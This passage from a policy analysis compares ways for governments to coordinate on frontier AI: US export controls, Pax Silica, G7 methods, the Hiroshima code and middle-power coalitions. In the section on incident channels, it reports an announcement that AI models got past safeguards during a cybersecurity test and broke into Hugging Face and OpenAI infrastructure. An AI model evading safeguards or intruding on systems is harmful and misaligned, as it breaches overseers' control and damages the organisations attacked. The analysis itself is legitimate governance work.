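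There is no public sign that the United States created a trusted partners scheme for countries. It has published no list of members, admission test or terms of use. It did create a temporary exemption for American organisations, which became unnecessary when the controls were lifted. Foreign organisations could then again seek access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access for cyber defence. Anthropic had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about joining and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model in the meantime.

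So access in July depended on which customers a company chose and on whether the Commerce Department continued to consent. The department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### What Pax Silica members have agreed

Pax Silica is the existing group closest to an American-led AI coalition, but it deals with supply chains. None of the three main texts its members have signed sets a safety rule for frontier models.

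The first is the founding declaration of December 2025, which more states have since joined. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the EU had signed to advance AI and supply chain security. Germany and Greece joined the same week. Canada, France and Italy were not on The National's list of members that month, so three of the seven G7 countries were outside the American project. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, had earlier listed Canada as a guest. By November the initiative had 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

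Thirty-five countries also signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a meeting on 25 June. They pledged to promote regulation that favours innovation and to mobilise private companies. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The declaration would offer little support to a government that wanted the coalition to impose tougher duties on developers.

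The San Francisco declaration of 15 November is about security. In the State Department's text, which Tulsa Today reproduced, the ten signatories record a common understanding of two things they want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They count as sensitive if their theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks.
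- **Critical infrastructure** means the physical and digital systems on which those supply chains depend, such as ports, communications networks and energy supplies.

The signatories call protection of both "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in important sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and supply chain security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The signatories also reaffirm that cooperating on enforcement is important, but each country would enforce its own policies. The text contains no deadlines, penalties or means of checking compliance.

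It contains no duty on model safety either. The signatories do not promise to test frontier models, report incidents or restrict a release, and they ask nothing of developers. The mention of misuse comes closest. A government could argue that a model's software is a sensitive technology and that helping someone build a weapon is misuse of it, but the passage defines what is worth protecting without specifying what anyone must do about it. The working group on security and resilience could take up model safety later if its members chose to.

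In its editorial the week after the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, The Standard still gave Pax Silica ten signatories and described it as a non-binding political declaration. Signing did not commit anyone to deal only with Washington. Within days, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing with Chinese leaders.

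Pax Silica offers its members some practical benefits. In June Helberg described a plan called Pax Pass, which would speed high-value AI goods through Panama by approving shipments in advance. The United States has not announced a similar arrangement for frontier models, though one with known conditions and approval before a crisis would be close to what allies wanted at Evian.

### What the US administration wants

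The Trump administration has been hostile to international AI rules for most of its term. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which France, China, India and dozens of other countries supported. Britain did not sign it either. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI.

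Helberg took the same position in 2026. When India joined Pax Silica in February, he presented the partnership as a counter to efforts that might constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). In June, while his own government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still in force, he told the members that governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

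The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because the administration objects to other governments limiting what American companies may do but has kept the right to limit them itself on security grounds. New models have also made the administration more cautious. After the Evian lunch, Trump said of AI, "We have to be very careful with it", and in September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. But he did not endorse the forum Lehane described, and the United States did not sign the Paris Call in November.

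An administration with these views might lead a coalition whose partners adopted American standards, but it would be much less likely to join one where they could outvote it or delay the release of an American model. Amodei and Hassabis were therefore asking Washington to take a role it had not publicly said it wanted.

### The danger of depending on the leader

The main objection is that a leader that can cut off its partners is a risk to them. In June the United States stopped foreigners from using two models and did not publish its evidence. The order made no exception for members of the G7 or of Pax Silica, so Japan, Singapore and Australia fared no better than countries with no ties to Washington. A hospital or bank that relied on such a model to find flaws in its systems would suddenly lose it, while criminals could keep using the tools they already had.

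The problem is worse because a government that can withdraw a model for security reasons can also threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or regulation. The June order is not evidence of such a threat, since Americans also lost access to the models and the stated concern was misuse. But the EU was worried enough about outside pressure that Regnier said its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" as officials prepared a wider technology dialogue with Washington. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, said governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

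Those who favour American leadership can reply that allies already run this risk. The Commerce Department will have the same legal power with or without a coalition, and partners that stay out of one give up a chance to influence how officials use that power. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for roughly this when he told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that all could apply similar standards. The United States would also suffer if it left its allies exposed. Ursula von der Leyen pointed out at the lunch that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so an attack on a European bank could cause losses in New York. The controls also lasted only 18 days, which suggests that officials felt some pressure to end them.

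Mutual dependence gives the United States a reason to keep its allies supplied, but it did not prevent the June order. The stronger argument in the reply is that a coalition could give partners a say, though whether it would depends on what the United States would agree to in writing. It could promise to warn partners before restricting a model, show their testing bodies the evidence in confidence, and maintain access for hospitals and other essential services while officials investigate. It could do all of this and still keep the power to stop a dangerous release.

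The statutory process that Anthropic requested would only partly help. It might protect a company from an arbitrary order, which would indirectly benefit the company's foreign customers. But Congress could write such a law without giving allied governments any right to notice or consultation, and a later Congress or president could change the terms. A country deciding whether to accept American leadership would have to judge how much to rely on a promise it could not enforce.

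## The view that the G7 should align national approaches

Governments would give up less by aligning their national approaches through the G7 than by joining an American-led coalition, where they would have to trust the United States without being able to bind it. Each G7 member would keep its own laws on frontier AI, but all of them would agree on which risks matter, what the main terms mean and how to test a model.

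### Why governments might agree on methods but not on laws

The G7 governments are unlikely to pass the same AI law. The EU can fine companies that break its AI Act, Japan's AI law mostly promotes research and use, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary accords, apart from its export order in June. But officials could still assess dangers in similar ways, even if their governments respond differently. They could use one definition of a serious incident, ask developers the same questions after one, and test for the same dangerous capabilities in comparable ways. A Japanese agency could then act on a Canadian report without first checking how Canada defines "serious", and a developer could describe an incident once for all seven governments.

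The G7 is also small. Seven governments and the EU can settle wording in a few meetings, and because the United States is a member, an agreement would cover the country where most frontier developers are based. The G20, which is larger, has done less. The G7 Research Group counted only five commitments on AI among the 195 that the G20 made at its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, most of them unambitious and focused on Africa. The group concluded that AI governance at the highest level depends on the G7. The comparison is good evidence that the G20 is a weak forum for this work, though the G7 could be weak too.

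President Macron made the political argument for alignment at the close of the Evian summit, while the American order against Anthropic's models was still in force. He called for better regulation of AI and warned of "non-coopération entre démocraties" (non-cooperation between democracies), according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026).

The G7 leaders cannot do the technical work. Before the summit, the G7 Research Group observed that none of them was an AI expert and that all knew very little about recent developments. Ministries, regulators and testing bodies would have to agree on the methods, and they can continue much of that work while leaders disagree about regulation.

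### Japan's position

Japan holds this view most clearly. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the meeting that produced the Paris Call by video. According to Libnanews (2026), she afterwards argued for more exchange between countries on risk assessment, citing the expertise of Japan's AI Safety Institute, but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that she called international cooperation indispensable and said Japan intended to host an AI summit as soon as it could.

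Japan's reluctance to commit to one approach may have kept it from signing the Paris Call. According to elbalad.news, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said that Japan had decided not to sign the meeting's final document, because no particular approach should be prejudged at this stage. However, the Dutch government lists Japan among the nine signatory countries. Japan may have signed later, since the call remained open. If it didn't, its own government is the better authority on what it signed. If Kihara's account still holds, three G7 members signed the Paris Call, not four.

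His explanation fits Takaichi's position. It also shows a weakness in that position, because a government that wants to leave every regulatory approach open can support shared methods indefinitely without agreeing to anything that binds developers.

At the digital ministers' meeting in October, Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate with other G7 members and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information. He also wanted Japan to build what he called an ecosystem for safe, secure and trustworthy AI with like-minded countries and the Global South. Takaichi has said that such projects should suit the circumstances of each country and region. In discussing frontier AI, she has also stressed cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

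Japan has an interest in aligning national approaches through the G7. As 春夏冬 points out, governments that created a new international body would have to compete from the start over its design and leadership. If they build on existing work, Japan can bring in the process it already runs.

### The Hiroshima code and the Friends Group

That process produced the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, which G7 leaders issued on 30 October 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code leaves each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way. It has eleven actions, several of which continue through a model's whole life, but they can be roughly grouped by when a developer would do most of the work:

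- Before release, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks, with the help of internal and independent outside testing. They should also take care over the data they use for training and protect personal data and intellectual property.
- At and after release, they should publish what a system can do, its limits and its appropriate uses. They should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse and deal with them, and where technically feasible they should help users recognise AI-generated content.
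- Throughout, they should share information and report incidents, adopt and disclose risk management policies, and protect their systems against intruders and insiders. The remaining three actions ask them to give priority to safety research, to work on problems such as climate change and health, and to support international technical standards.

The code covered most of the dangers that governments were discussing three years later. Its list of risks for developers to pay attention to includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that might copy themselves or train other models. But it sets no common test for any of these and no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Two companies could both follow the code, find the same capability and make opposite decisions about release. By October 2026, 31 organisations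 had submitted reports under the process in the revised format. The developers' reports describe what each company does but do not set a common threshold for holding a model back.

Governments outside the G7 can associate themselves with this work through the Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. Members declare their support but have no known duty to pass a law, test a model or report an incident. Australia and Singapore appear to have been members since the launch, but this is not certain because 春夏冬 gives only the number of members for August 2026, not their names.

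Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which had 52 members in October 2026. The community aims to help member governments put the Hiroshima process into practice and to persuade more AI companies to report, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This could help a government with few AI specialists, which could model its national guidance on the code and ask local companies to report in the same format as companies elsewhere. The government would still have no vote on what the G7 adds to the code next.

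### What the leaders and ministers asked for in 2026

At Evian, the leaders requested assessments of financial stability, productivity and labour markets, which were mainly a job for finance officials. The leaders also wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*.

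Financial stability is the most urgent of the three subjects, because many banks use the same software and a flaw in it could expose them all at once. Economists can study productivity and employment over years, but a supervisor may have only hours to warn banks about an attack. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) was already working on the subject, and in a September 2025 statement it encouraged governments to monitor AI developments, address emerging cyber risks early and work with companies and academics.

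The French chair's statement of 20 October addresses frontier models much more directly. According to 春夏冬, the ministers discussed the dangers of cyber attack, weapons development and loss of control, then measures developers could take to identify, assess and reduce them. France specified that these measures could apply at every stage, including before deployment and before a model goes on the market. Checks before release matter because some harm is hard to reverse once a model is public, but they can also delay a product, and governments disagree most about who should have the power to impose that delay. The ministers did not agree on any mandatory measures.

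The ministers also saw signs that their national approaches were already converging. The statement describes a need for a coordinated and converging approach to identifying risks and incidents, understanding them, and sharing information about them. Governments could meet that need with separate reporting laws, as long as the reports contained comparable information. Jiji Press reported that the ministers also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, which continues a discussion they had promised in May.

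The ministers favoured existing bodies over new ones for the technical work. They named the international testing network, the Hiroshima reporting framework, an OECD working party on AI governance, and standards organisations such as ISO-IEC and its European counterparts. Developers and independent experts would take part voluntarily.

### How a serious incident might pass through the four channels

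In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later announced that its own models had got past safeguards during an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). If a similar break-in reached software that banks in several G7 countries use, each of the four existing G7 channels would probably deal with a different part of it.

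The cybersecurity working group would be the natural place to start because its members are the national cyber agencies. They could share technical signs of the intrusion and tell one another which flaw to repair. They might not yet know whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

Financial supervisors would need to find out which banks use the affected software and whether payments are at risk. They could compare findings in the cyber expert group and advise finance ministers and central bank governors on whether banks should disconnect a supplier.

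Foreign ministries would become involved if a government suspected that another state was responsible. Their channel is the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which G7 leaders decided to create at their 2016 summit in Japan. At its first meeting, the delegations discussed international law, norms of behaviour and measures to build confidence between states, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group (ISCG)*. These would be the right subjects if a state had launched the attack, but would help little if a developer had lost control of its own model during a test.

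The digital and technology working group could then ask the model's developer which tests it had run, what the model was supposed to be doing, and whether other companies' models could behave the same way. Cyber agencies and bank supervisors would want those answers early, because they can't judge whether an attack will continue without knowing what is carrying it out.

No public G7 procedure sets out how information should move between the four channels during an AI incident. France wanted the high-level group that ministers considered in October to fill this gap. Senior officials could agree on one account of the facts, choose which channel should lead, and give the developer a single point of contact. They could also prevent one ministry from telling banks that an attack was over while another was still checking whether the model had stopped. The group could not order a developer to shut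 down a model, so the government with authority over the company would still have to act.

### Why the high-level group does not exist

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, told the French Senate on 4 November that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for the group but had failed. According to topontiki.gr, citing Politico, the United States was not prepared to issue a joint statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

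An anonymous White House official told Politico that France had proposed a vaguely defined body that would create "unnecessary bureaucracy", and pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Under the October statement, the group would coordinate the G7's tracks, but Le Hénanff told senators that it would also assess the security of the most advanced models and exchange information on risks and incidents. Assessing models would require laboratories, specialists and access to the models, whereas a few senior officials could handle coordination between ministries.

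Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December, as UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) also reported. No agreement had become public by early December.

France has not said publicly whether invited countries could join. A presidency could invite them to particular sessions, but a group that exchanged details of ongoing incidents would probably begin with the same participants as the October session on AI security. Australia and Singapore would then depend on a member to pass on a warning in time.

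### Does consensus leave the decision to the least willing member?

The failure of the French proposal supports the main objection to this view, which is that any member can block a joint text, so the least willing member decides how much the group does. Officials can avoid open disagreement by choosing softer words or an easier subject. Shamir and Khullar give an example from 2025, when the G7's flagship AI initiatives were a challenge to speed up government use of AI and a plan to help smaller businesses adopt it, neither of which anyone had much reason to oppose.

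Soft wording can also make an agreement look larger than it is. The day after the October meeting, Jiji Press reported that the G7 had agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Two weeks later, Le Hénanff explained to senators why she had no commitment from the United States.

Supporters can answer that the United States, the least willing member, is also the one whose participation matters most. The other six governments could adopt a stronger text without it, but they would have little authority over most frontier developers. Although the United States would not create a body to deal with malicious uses of AI, it was willing to warn about them jointly. Within a week of Le Hénanff's testimony, the G7 foreign ministers issued their November warning about such uses as a joint statement, as Day.Az's *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb*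 reported.

The other members can also continue in smaller groups. Le Hénanff said France would keep working with other Europeans and would use INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, and Inria, a public research institute for digital science. French and Japanese officials discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November, at their first talks on digital policy in almost two years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). Canada and the United Kingdom agreed in 2025 on a partnership between their AI safety institutes. If such pairs develop a method that works, the whole G7 could adopt it later with less argument.

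This reply is stronger for some kinds of alignment than for others. Governments can compare test methods with little political difficulty, and a voluntary standard can spread even if one of them ignores it. A definition of "serious incident" is harder to agree on because, in some countries, it may determine when a company has to report to the authorities or withdraw a product. A government that opposes such duties has good reason to resist the definition too. This view depends on separating methods from laws, and that separation is weakest where a shared method would trigger legal duties.

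The American request to wait may mean that the United States wants to settle its own method before discussing others. If its assessment is good and it publishes it, the other members could adopt much of it, and alignment would in practice mean following the American approach, but they will have nothing to align with if the assessment stays secret. The United States declined the high-level group and, as holder of the 2027 presidency, will also decide whether the group returns to the agenda.

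## The view that middle powers should act together

Governments that want more than the United States will accept may have to work without it. None of them can demand much alone. To an American developer, Canada or Australia is one customer among many, and either country would lose more than the company in a dispute. Together, the middle powers have large markets, skilled researchers, electricity, minerals and several parts of the chip supply chain. Supporters of this view want them to bargain jointly for reliable access to frontier models and for a say in how safe those models must be.

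### Carney's argument

Canada's prime minister made the best-known case for this view in *Davos 2026*, his January speech to the World Economic Forum (Carney, 2026). He argued that countries negotiating alone with a dominant power do so from weakness. They take what it offers and compete with one another to be the most accommodating, which he called "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination".

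He also argued that countries can share the cost of independence, because investing together is cheaper than each building its own defences. He wanted different coalitions for different problems, such as buyers' clubs for critical minerals, rather than a permanent bloc. On AI, he said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the dominant powers and the largest cloud computing companies.

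The case for acting together is strongest when countries want the same thing from the same company. If ten governments jointly ask an American developer for assured access, the developer risks losing ten contracts by refusing. Joint safety demands are harder to agree on, because governments differ on how much delay a safety check is worth. The US government could also overrule a developer that accepted the terms.

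Carney also wants the great powers involved. In September he urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. He seems to see a coalition of middle powers as a way to enter that wider negotiation with something to offer.

### What Canada has signed, and with what money

Canada began with European partners, reaching a series of agreements on AI and quantum technology with the EU, the United Kingdom and Germany when G7 ministers met in Montreal in December 2025, The Logic reported.

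Canada's partnership with Germany has gone furthest. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) announced on 14 February that the two countries had signed a declaration of intent to cooperate on computing infrastructure, research and training. They also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which they want to work with other trusted partners to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. The announcement gave no budget for the declaration or the alliance.

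In June, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* set out a larger ambition for the alliance, whose members would use common AI models, share digital infrastructure and adopt the same evaluation standards. The strategy reports that Canada signed 20 economic and defence partnerships in a year, 11 of which cover AI. It also describes a technology partnership with Australia and India that the three governments are still formalising. According to the AI Governance Tracker, Finland is considering whether to take part in the alliance.

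Most of the money is for Canada itself. The strategy promises an extra C$700 million to help smaller Canadian firms pay for computing and C$500 million for a fund to invest in growing technology companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reported that the government announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn. This spending may give Canada more to bring to an alliance, but no joint fund for the alliance has become public.

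The alliance may not need the budget of a frontier lab to be useful. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has called it an alternative to the hyperscalers and hegemons. Koetsier explains in *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’* that the point is to give Canadians a real choice rather than to beat OpenAI. A bank that lost access to an American model could keep much of its business running on Cohere's, but it would still lack the strongest tool for finding flaws in its own systems.

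Some of Carney's supporters thought he had been slow to follow up his speech. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one policy adviser said at a private event in Ottawa in June that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser proposed building a coalition with bargaining power. Solomon brought like-minded ministers together on 18 September to discuss AI safety, but Canada has not announced any joint demand to developers.

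### Bargaining for access and safety

One way to bargain is to offer computing power. Developers do not have enough data centres for inference, the task of answering users' requests. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the idea in a podcast interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. A country would build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American companies. In return, the companies would promise that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in that country.

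Leicht would have countries sign these contracts with the companies because a treaty with Washington could collapse in an unrelated dispute. If the US government later tried to cut off foreign users, a company with large investments abroad would lobby for an exemption. Not every country can get such terms. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, he says the United Arab Emirates could not ask for much in its own deals because it already had trouble persuading Washington to export the chips.

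A contract of this kind would protect a country better against a company's neglect than against a sudden government order. No contract can require an American company to break American law, and Anthropic obeyed the June order at once. Lobbying takes time, so it would help most if a restriction lasted for months. The contract would also work better if several countries insisted on the same terms. Otherwise, a developer could build in whichever country demanded the least.

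Governments could also use their power as buyers to set safety conditions. Canada's strategy suggests that democracies pool their procurement, but it does not attach such conditions. For example, the health ministries of several countries could issue a joint tender that requires the supplier to let the buyers' evaluators test a model before hospitals use it, to report serious incidents to every buyer, and to give notice before withdrawing the model. A company might refuse these terms from one small country but would be more reluctant to lose several health systems as customers.

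Under its strategy, Canada also uses public purchasing to win customers for Canadian companies, and it wants the alliance to open foreign contracts to them. Money a government spends on Cohere supports an alternative supplier, but it can't also be used to buy from Anthropic with conditions that could change how a frontier developer behaves. An article in Policy Options argues that Canada should buy from Canadian firms where they win on merit, because speed of adoption matters more than country of origin.

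Safety conditions do little unless buyers can check that they are met, and few countries have enough specialists to do so. Britain has the most expertise to share. After its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to compare evaluation methods regularly and to explore coordinated tests. According to the text reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, they will also send sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. On 1 December, elbalad.news reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked the institute to offer its expertise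 to other countries.

But even a skilled institute can test only the models it can access. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic for the first time did not give the British institute access to its latest model, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026). Joint purchasing could help, because buyers can make testing a condition of sale. Without such a condition, governments that share their evaluators could still lack access to new models.

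### Building a frontier model together

Owning a model is the surest protection against losing access to someone else's. Just after the June order, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) described how a group of democracies might build one. In the interview, Leicht put the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expected it to rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay. Governments would have to pay, because private investors in these countries could not raise enough.

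The money would go to a new company run like a frontier developer. It would hire leading engineers, give them about three million of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and limit politicians' involvement. Each country would appoint one senior official to explain the engineers' needs to ministers and the ministers' concerns to the engineers. The members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that none could easily leave.

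Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees and may prefer their own deals. The United States would also have good reason to draw members away one at a time. For instance, it could offer Britain data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht is not sure Britain would refuse.

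Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no obvious way to earn the money back. He compares the model to a warplane, which a state buys because it wants one, not because it expects a profit. That comparison might persuade a defence ministry, but a state can usually fly its warplanes without a rival's permission. The project would depend on American chips, and at first on American AI coding tools, and Washington could restrict both.

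The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes a cheaper version, in which members would share research costs and bet on methods the leading companies don't use, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world through robots. If today's methods reach their limits, the club would not have to repeat everything the Americans had paid for. Leicht dismisses this sort of plan because he expects underfunded exploratory research to produce its first results only after American companies have built far more powerful systems. The club would protect its members only if the leading companies slowed down.

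### Would withholding Dutch machines work?

Leicht proposes that the coalition get the chips and coding tools by threatening to withhold something the United States needs. His main example is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto chips. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls ASML Europe's most rigorous test of this kind of leverage, and would have middle powers combine their leverage first and try to build a model only if that failed.

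The coalition would not control ASML's exports. ASML is a private company, and the Dutch government licenses exports of its advanced machines, so the Netherlands would have to decide whether to restrict them and would bear most of the loss. ASML also depends on American suppliers and makes the light sources for its best machines in California. The US government could block exports of those parts, and ASML would then struggle to build machines for anyone.

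Withholding machines would also hurt the coalition. ASML would lose sales, and its customers would have more reason to pay for a rival technology. The first factories affected would mostly be in Taiwan and South Korea, where companies make the leading AI chips and the memory that goes with them. Those factories would also make the coalition's own three million chips.

Timing also favours Washington. Factories could keep using the machines they have, so a shortage would build up slowly unless ASML also stopped supplying spare parts and repairs. Leicht lists tariffs, less intelligence sharing, blocked chip exports and pressure over Ukraine among the possible US responses, and a Dutch government could face all of these long before an American developer ran short of chips.

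*ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, believes no region controls enough of the supply chain to direct events by deciding who gets chips. He has a commercial interest in light regulation, but the difficulties above support his view. ASML's machines probably work better as a deterrent, giving Washington a reason not to cut Europe off completely, than as leverage to gain access to a particular model. That leverage would be stronger if other members promised to compensate the Netherlands and respond together to American tariffs, but none has publicly offered to.

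Middle powers can gain leverage by offering help as well as by making threats. Kendall has said that Britain should become "an indispensable partner" in the technologies that matter most (Computer Weekly, *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech*). An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the United States needs middle powers to beat China, so they should set terms for their help. This is safer than withholding machines because both sides gain while the deal lasts. But it also ties the middle powers to American success, which would leave them little reason to ask for a slower race.

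### Restraining the leading powers

Some researchers want middle powers to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because they consider it dangerous. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Alex Amadori and colleagues argue that whoever first automates AI research could gain a lead that no one else could ever close. They use the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power allying itself with the winner and hoping that the winner avoids a catastrophe and respects its ally's sovereignty.

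Their alternative is a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would work in stages:

- Countries sign, but the agreement takes effect only once the signatories have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. No country has to confront a superpower early and alone.
- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing AI services from them.
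- If an outsider crosses an agreed line in its AI research, all members impose the same penalty at the same time. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Countries that join would accept checks on their own AI work. The proposal would borrow these checks from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The draft would leave the details of inspections to separate arrangements, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

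The population threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output but have less than a tenth of its people. To meet it, they would need India or several other large countries, many of which worry more about missing out on AI than about superintelligence.

The import ban would also hurt members, who would have to give up American AI services just as their competitors were adopting them. Washington could offer any member an exemption in return for leaving the group. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. The self-defence clause is the most dangerous part, since the most likely targets have nuclear weapons. The authors accept that economic pressure may fail if a superpower believes superintelligence is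 close, so their plan depends on countries acting early, when the threat is hardest to prove to voters.

Leicht disagrees with the aim as well as the method. He thinks an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because American strategy depends on reaching advanced AI first, so Washington would almost certainly refuse. He also considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to carry out. He would rather ban closed loops in which AI systems improve themselves, because governments could not monitor such loops with their current oversight. A middle-power coalition could ask for this narrower ban without first threatening an embargo.

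### Australia and Singapore

The two countries would bring different things to a coalition and run different risks by joining one.

| | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| What it could contribute | Land, energy and minerals; an AI safety institute | Chip factories, data centres and ties across South-East Asia |
| What it depends on | American models and chips; American military protection | American models and chips; imported energy; open trade |
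| Ties to Washington | Treaty ally; member of Five Eyes and Pax Silica | Close defence partner without a mutual defence treaty; member of Pax Silica |
| Ties to Beijing | China is its largest trading partner; the two agreed in November 2026 to a dialogue on AI safety | China is its largest trading partner; the two discussed AI in healthcare and manufacturing in November 2026 |

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, Australia's government set out to attract investment in data centres and other infrastructure, spread the benefits of AI and keep Australians safe. These aims suit a deal that exchanges computing for access, and Leicht names Australia as an attractive place for the coalition's computers. Canada already works with Australia's AI Safety Institute on evaluation.

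Leicht's confidence that Australia would help to found a rival to American AI is harder to accept. He doubts that Britain and Japan would do so because they rely on American protection, but Australia does too, and is counting on the United States for nuclear-powered submarines. That dependence would make an Australian government hesitate even if Washington never mentioned AI. Australia is more likely to join a coalition that shares evaluators or agrees on terms of purchase, since neither would require it to choose between the United States and its other partners.

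Singapore's December 2023 national strategy aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 and to secure more computing power. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wants to use AI for the country's benefit but keep it under human control, according to The Straits Times. As a small trading state, Singapore has good reason to want common rules, but an agreement that banned AI services from non-members would damage its business as a regional hub.

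Some plans would leave Singapore out. Leicht wants a coalition of liberal democracies, and the European Council on Foreign Relations names Australia as a potential member of its club but not Singapore. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) places Singapore among the non-democracies that signed the September call. Carney's approach could include Singapore more easily, because he accepts that partners will not share all of Canada's values and would form a separate group for each problem. Singapore could then help test models or secure supply chains without joining a political bloc.

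### Competing for investment and falling short on money

Middle powers want many of the same things, and this makes them rivals. Canada is seeking money from the United Arab Emirates for its data centres while the Emirates build their own. Canada has also set aside C$1.7 billion to attract leading researchers, some of whom will presumably come from partner countries. France wants Mistral to succeed, Canada wants the same for Cohere, and both companies sell to governments looking for an alternative to American suppliers.

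Governments that compete on electricity prices and building permits could still all refuse to host a developer that would not guarantee access. Investment in one country can also benefit another. Hypertec, a Canadian company, has announced a $5 billion plan for AI infrastructure in Europe, which Canada's strategy presents as a national success. But no agreement prevents a government from dropping the access requirement to win a data centre, and a minister facing an election may care more about the jobs.

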